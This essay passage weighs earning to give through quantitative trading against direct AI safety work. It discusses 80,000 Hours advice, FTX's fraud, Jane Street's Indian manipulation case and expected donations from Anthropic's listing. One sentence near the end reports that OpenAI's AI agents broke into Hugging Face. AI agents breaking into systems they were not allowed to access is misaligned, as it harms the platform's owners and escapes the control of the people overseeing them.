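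An excellent trader who would be an average researcher should usually stay in trading. If the second-best applicant could do the research about as well, W is close to zero, and even a modest donation does more good. 80,000 Hours generally prefers direct work and says that someone well suited to one of its priority careers would need much higher earnings for donating to do more good. It accepts that quantitative trading can pay enough.

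But for an ordinary trader who could lead a research team, direct work looks better. At a less profitable firm, they might earn $300,000 a year and donate $100,000. With p at 0.7 and m at 1, that donation is worth $70,000, less than half the lower estimate for a senior hire.

If safety organisations have turned someone down, W is zero for those posts but perhaps not for others. In 2019, 80,000 Hours put the success rate for applications to effective altruist organisations at under 10%, so one rejection is weak evidence that the person would be turned down elsewhere. Reaching the final round several times is encouraging. Never getting past the first test is a reason to try a different kind of safety work, or to earn and give for a while. 80,000 Hours also recommends applying to other kinds of employer and taking jobs that build skills that will be useful even if the preferred career never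 works out.

Trading for a few years first can also build career capital, meaning skills, contacts, savings and reputation that help in later jobs. Traders learn programming, teamwork and strategy, and their savings can make a nonprofit salary easier to accept. But 80,000 Hours warns that they make few contacts outside the firm and learn little about global problems at work. An engineer who builds machine-learning systems probably gains more career capital for AI safety than a trader who mainly learns how one market behaves.

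Delaying direct work also makes it less valuable. In the 2018 survey, the median respondent considered one good hire now as valuable as two people of the same ability who arrived two years later. Taken literally, this means a person who trades for two years would have to return twice as useful to make up for the wait, unless their donations filled the gap. The question confused some respondents, and 80,000 Hours cautioned against changing plans because of it. Still, some value does seem to be lost by waiting, and a trader who intends to switch should set a date for reconsidering before a large bonus makes it harder to leave.

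The choice also changes for someone who expects transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, within three years. A graduate whose pay rises from $300,000 to $600,000 and then $1 million, and who gives half, would donate $950,000 in that time. The larger donations would come last, when an organisation would have little time left to hire anyone with them. The average of $1 million a year over a long career can't be used to estimate what the graduate could give in those three years.

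Short timelines do not always favour research. If transformative AI is three years away, a student who needs two years of training has only one year left to contribute, while an established trader with $2 million in savings can fund other people's work immediately. The case for direct work is strongest for an experienced engineer whom a safety team wants to hire today. For everyone else, how soon their money or work would be useful matters more than the expected date of transformative AI alone.

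### Does quantitative trading do harm?

80,000 Hours tells readers to refuse seriously harmful jobs even if they think their donations would do more good than the job does damage, because people who believe they are the exception are almost certainly wrong. Its main example is Bankman-Fried's fraud. The charity considers most quantitative trading roughly neutral, so in its view almost all the good a trader does comes from donations.

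Part of the economic case for fast trading is that it narrows the gap between bids and offers. Market makers also let investors trade immediately, and arbitrage aligns prices across exchanges, so an investor is less likely to overpay by choosing the wrong one.

The case against quantitative trading is that firms race to trade first. When a share price rises on one exchange, a firm with a faster connection can buy at the old price on another before the market maker there updates its offer. Investors gain almost nothing from seeing the correct price a millisecond earlier. The market maker loses money and may charge everyone slightly more to cover the risk, while rival firms spend heavily on faster equipment.

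According to one of the posts collected under 80,000 Hours' *How much do hedge fund traders earn?*, parts of quantitative finance are a socially useless competition over who gets the money, but this is a fairly weak objection because wealth is so unequal that the loser is very unlikely to be a poor African farmer. That may be true of the money that changes hands, but it doesn't address the waste of skilled people and equipment, which would occur however rich the losers were.

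Manipulation is a more serious charge than waste, and Jane Street now faces it in India. The Securities and Exchange Board of India accused the firm of distorting the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, in its *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* (2025). According to *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025), the allegation is that four entities linked to Jane Street moved the index on 18 days between January 2023 and March 2025 to benefit much larger positions in options. These contracts pay out according to the level of the index on a set day.

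Such a scheme could be profitable even if the share trades lost money. If a firm lost $1 million pushing the index down but gained $10 million on its options, it would be $9 million ahead at the expense of the people on the other side of its trades. Those people might be small investors, and the argument from inequality would do little to justify their losses.

The regulator put the unlawful gains at 48.4 billion rupees, then worth about $570 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Jane Street had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years, so the disputed amount is about 13% of that total. The regulator barred the firm from the market, then lifted the ban after Jane Street deposited the disputed amount in an escrow account. The firm had not resumed trading in India by early October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India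 Securities Court* (2026).

Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares rose while the firm was selling, the opposite of what one would expect if its sales were driving the price down. The firm also argues that earlier surveillance reports found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). The regulator replied that Jane Street had enough material to answer the charges and should explain its trading (Business Standard, 2026, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*).

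The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether manipulation took place. On 21 October 2026 it reserved its decision on a narrower question, whether the regulator must hand over order records that include the other parties to the trades. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the regulator still describes the matter as under investigation. The regulator issued its 2025 order without first hearing the firm, so the order is weaker evidence than a judgment after a full hearing would be.

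The allegation concerns particular trades in one market, and most people at Jane Street probably had nothing to do with them. But a bonus can depend on the whole firm's profits, and a new trader may know little about how other desks earn theirs. Applicants can at least ask which markets and strategies they would work on, and whether they could refuse a trade they thought was wrong.

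## How did the advice change with FTX and with the supply of money and people?

80,000 Hours moved away from earning to give in 2015, seven years before FTX failed, when it argued that only a small proportion of people should do it. The main reason, Benjamin Todd said that year, was that money for effective altruism had grown faster than the number of people who could use it well. He expected this to continue. He called the surplus a "funding overhang" and saw it in efforts to build the movement and in longtermist work, which aims to protect the far future and includes much of AI safety. He was less sure that global health had one.

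### The surplus before FTX failed

Between 2017 and 2019, Todd thought the number of people might be catching up with the supply of money. No new donor had appeared on the scale of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Then technology shares soared and FTX made its founders very rich.

In a 2021 post for 80,000 Hours, Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, up from about $10 billion in 2015. Moskovitz and the FTX founders accounted for $39 billion of it. The movement had about 7,400 active members and was spending roughly $420 million a year, around 1% of the committed money. Todd called these figures extremely rough. He illustrated the overhang with rounded numbers that he described as semi-made-up:

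| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| People in the movement | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly income from the money, at 2% | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of employing 30% of the people at $100,000 each | $75 million | $225 million |
| Left over each year | $125 million | $775 million |

The number of people tripled in this example, but the surplus grew sixfold. Todd concluded that the people in shortest supply were grantmakers, founders, and researchers with ideas for large projects, because they could put money to use. He would typically have preferred one more suitable person in such a role to a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. He valued an additional person in a supporting role as much as a donor giving between $400,000 and $4 million a year. A trader donating $500,000 a year would be near the bottom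 of that range.

Todd thought FTX's success was arguably a huge vindication of earning to give. But each new fortune reduced the value of the next donation, so he advised people early in their careers to consider other options first. He made exceptions for people with unusually high earnings, donors who could find small projects that large foundations overlook, and causes that still lacked money.

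MacAskill was even more optimistic about the money in May 2022. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, he put Bankman-Fried's wealth at an estimated $24 billion and expected him to give away essentially all of it. He calculated that the movement could spend about $2 billion a year from investment returns alone. FTX's grantmaking arm, the Future Fund, hoped to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year. MacAskill therefore wanted more projects that could absorb large sums, even if each dollar achieved somewhat less.

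Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, and MacAskill wrote that funding could drop a lot "if FTX crashes". They were thinking of a market crash or a stronger competitor, and neither mentioned fraud. Most of the FTX money had also been promised but not yet given. In 2021 its founders were giving only millions of dollars a year, because they could not easily sell their stakes.

### The collapse and its two effects

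In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and the exchange could not pay them. Bankman-Fried had let Alameda use their deposits, which left FTX about $8 billion short. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

FTX's collapse made money scarcer. The Future Fund could not pay many of the grants it had promised, and the people it had drawn into AI safety had to compete for less money. Some effective altruists responded by calling for a revival of earning to give. They wanted more detailed career advice than "start a company or go into quantitative finance", financial help for founders who promised most of their equity to charity, and more prestige for ordinary donors. Others concluded instead that the movement should stop chasing fortunes and look for people willing to work for very little. A volunteer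 at an effective altruist organisation replied that capable people who feel underpaid tend to leave for jobs such as consulting.

80,000 Hours responded to the shortage by lowering its recommendation for founding new projects, partly because less money was available to fund them and partly because so many people had already started one. It did not correspondingly raise its recommendation for earning to give.

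FTX also changed the moral side of the advice. In May 2023, 80,000 Hours said it now used Bankman-Fried as a negative example and was more sceptical of highly ambitious earning to give, meaning attempts to become extremely rich, though it did not rule them out. It advised readers to look for large gains only after limiting the possible harm, and not to do things that seem very wrong by common sense for the sake of a greater good. The charity also put more emphasis on character and began to vet its case studies more thoroughly.

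80,000 Hours thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's "naive maximising" had contributed to the decisions that ruined FTX. The risk-neutral rule he took from trading is safe only over many small, independent bets. Someone who stakes a whole company may have nothing left to bet after one loss, and at FTX the customers bore much of the loss.

### Does the fraud count against salaried trading?

FTX's collapse counts only slightly against a salaried job in trading. Bankman-Fried controlled both the exchange that held customers' deposits and the firm that spent them, and almost nobody could overrule him. A trader at Jane Street works with the firm's own capital and reports to managers. 80,000 Hours likewise worries about corruption mainly among people who might become extremely rich, rather than among accountants, engineers or doctors who earn to give.

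Quantitative traders fall somewhere between these groups. An employee earning $1 million a year has far more money than most engineers but does not control a company, while a partner may have both wealth and power. The employee can still make Bankman-Fried's moral mistake on a smaller scale by telling themselves that a donation excuses a dishonest trade. If they leave to start a firm, as Bankman-Fried did, they no longer have managers who might object.

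80,000 Hours recommends quantitative trading less strongly than it used to, but FTX may not be the reason. An older profile, *Trading in quantitative hedge funds (for earning to give)*, labelled the career "Recommended" and singled out Jane Street for its fast growth, high pay and good culture. The current label is "Sometimes recommended". The older profile is undated, so the downgrade could have come before or after FTX's collapse.

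The current profile puts more weight than the older one on an argument already made in 2015, that most people can do more good by working directly on a problem. Lower pay doesn't explain the change, because the older profile put mean earnings at over $1 million a year, about the same as the current estimate. In both versions, the charity thought the work was probably not very harmful.

### The return of the surplus

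By the end of 2025, many effective altruists expected another large influx of money, this time from Anthropic. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, argued that donors should give before it arrived. In his example, a charity receives $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. If a donor gives it $200,000 now instead of splitting the money evenly between the two years, the extra $100,000 adds 9% to this year's funding, whereas it would add only 1% to next year's.

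Early donations can also prepare a charity to use more money later, since hiring and training take time. Kaufman regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before a large foundation began to fund it, and he was considering donating from his savings as well as his income. But he acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, and that its staff might have to wait years to sell their shares or might support different causes.

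Others concluded in early 2026 that earning to give would matter less in future. They assumed that if a cause gets twice as much money, the next dollar may do only half as much good. On that assumption, with the tenfold increase in Kaufman's example, $100,000 given this year would do as much good as $1 million given next year. The assumption could easily be too pessimistic. If the number of capable organisations doubles along with the money, the next dollar may do as much good as before. It does half as much good only if good projects are slow to appear, so the argument depends heavily on a shortage of people.

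Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In September 2026 he said he expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The figure covers every cause, from universities to food banks. The projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, according to Stan (2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

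Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). When Kaufman wrote, people were talking about a valuation of $300 billion, and a prediction market implied a listing in mid-2027.

### Pledged, sellable and donated money

Very little of Anthropic's promised money has reached charities so far. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out who has promised what and when they can sell. The table restates the amounts at the 23 November share price of $87.64.

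| Source | Approximate value | What has to happen before charities get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The fund already holds the shares, but Anthropic has announced no timetable for grants |
| Shares pledged by employees | $21 billion | Most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $49 billion | Anthropic pays this in shares too, so its value also depends on the price |
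| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $118 billion | The pledge isn't legally binding, and the founders must wait up to a year to sell all their shares |

The co-founders' promise is the largest and the least certain. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued their holdings at about $99 billion, based on the last private share price. A few weeks later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, although the co-founders had not promised any more shares.

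Employees who can sell shares may still take years to fund anything, because many are likely to use donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing the money on. The gifts that charities have received so far are small. Anthropic has promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to recipients including a food bank and a homeless shelter.

No reliable figure exists for how much will go to AI safety, and Anthropic's co-founders have not yet chosen their recipients. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many Anthropic founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, so AI safety is likely to benefit. But the movement also supports other causes. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes a group of donors who gave to improve the lives of farm animals. The US Treasury secretary told CNBC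 that at least one Anthropic co-founder plans to donate to a government savings programme for American children.

Even a small share would make a large difference to AI safety. Excluding the co-founders' promises, those in the table total about $144 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $144 million a year, about as much as its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave to technical AI safety research in 2025.

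The field may struggle to spend the new money. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* cites an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expects enough money for 100 organisations the size of GiveWell and expects it to arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. The shortage that Todd described in 2021 has therefore probably returned, and a trader who could become a good grantmaker or run a new organisation has a stronger reason to leave finance than at any time since FTX failed.

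### Reasons not to rely on the new money

The clearest reason for caution is that so much of the money depends on one company, Anthropic, as it once did on FTX. The promises other than the co-founders' pledge lost about $12 billion in value within four days of the listing. The comparison with FTX concerns concentration, not fraud, because Anthropic must publish its accounts as a listed company and nobody has accused it of taking customers' money. If its shares fell by 80%, the loss Todd once imagined for FTX, those promises would still be worth about $29 billion. By comparison, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has directed just over $8 billion to all causes since 2014.

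A crash could still do serious damage, because several funders would lose money at the same time. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic and have transferred their stake to a nonprofit. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends partly on what those companies are worth. For example, Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face.

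In 2021, Todd advised donors to hold different investments from other effective altruists, so that they would not all lose their wealth at once. A trader's salary may provide the same protection, since market makers can do well when prices swing sharply. Jane Street offers less of this protection than it once did because of its own stake in Anthropic.

This is also the best argument against giving everything early, because a donor who had kept some money back in 2022 could have rescued good projects when FTX's grants disappeared. Kaufman's argument is strongest for money that helps an organisation prepare for growth, and weaker for money that only lets it commit to salaries it can't pay if the new donors don't appear.

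People who change jobs take a bigger risk than donors. Some left paid work to start AI safety projects with FTX's support and lost their funding within months. One person who remembers that period guesses that hundreds may have made decisions they later regretted, but nobody seems to have counted them. A trader considering such a move now could treat Anthropic's promises as a reason to apply for grants, but would be safer resigning only after someone has agreed to pay.

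### What can smaller donors still do?

Independent donors can pay for work that large funders avoid. American law limits how much one person can give to a candidate, so a billionaire can't simply replace a thousand smaller donors. Private foundations can't fund election campaigns and face tight restrictions on lobbying. A trader giving from their own salary isn't subject to a foundation's legal constraints and doesn't have its reputation to protect.

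Anthropic itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But critics fear that donors who owe their wealth to Anthropic will prefer technical research to campaigns for a halt to AI development, and will not fund people who consider the company reckless. If the critics are right, groups that campaign for a halt or call Anthropic reckless will remain short of money while other parts of AI safety have more than they can use. A trader's donation to one of these groups could then do more good than the average donation in the field, provided the group does good work.

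The number of large funders is growing slowly. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than her and Moskovitz. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder. He expects medium-sized donors to play an outsize role.

### Has AI equity replaced trading?

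AI company shares have overtaken trading as a source of promised donations. If everyone at Jane Street gave away a tenth of their pay, at the record 2025 level, they would donate about $940 million a year. At that rate, they would need more than 20 years to equal what Anthropic's employees have already pledged, not counting the company's matching donations. Neither group has published a comparable total for the money that has reached AI safety organisations. Trading was probably never the field's main source of money, since Moskovitz's Facebook fortune paid for more of it.

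A student choosing a career can't simply swap trading for a job at Anthropic. Anthropic's early employees became rich because they joined when the company was worth far less. Someone who joins now gets shares in a company already valued at about $1.5 trillion, and Anthropic matches newer employees' pledges at one to one, compared with three to one for longer-serving employees. Many early employees also joined to do direct work rather than for the pay, so they were not earning to give in the usual sense. A graduate who believes that building advanced AI is harmful could not count the job as earning to give.

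80,000 Hours has not yet updated its main advice on earning to give to account for the new fortunes. Its page still describes Bankman-Fried as charged with fraud, though he was convicted in 2023. 80,000 Hours says there that earning to give usually isn't the best way to have an impact, but is most worth considering for causes that are shorter of money than of people. Whether AI safety is shorter of money than of people now depends on the organisation.
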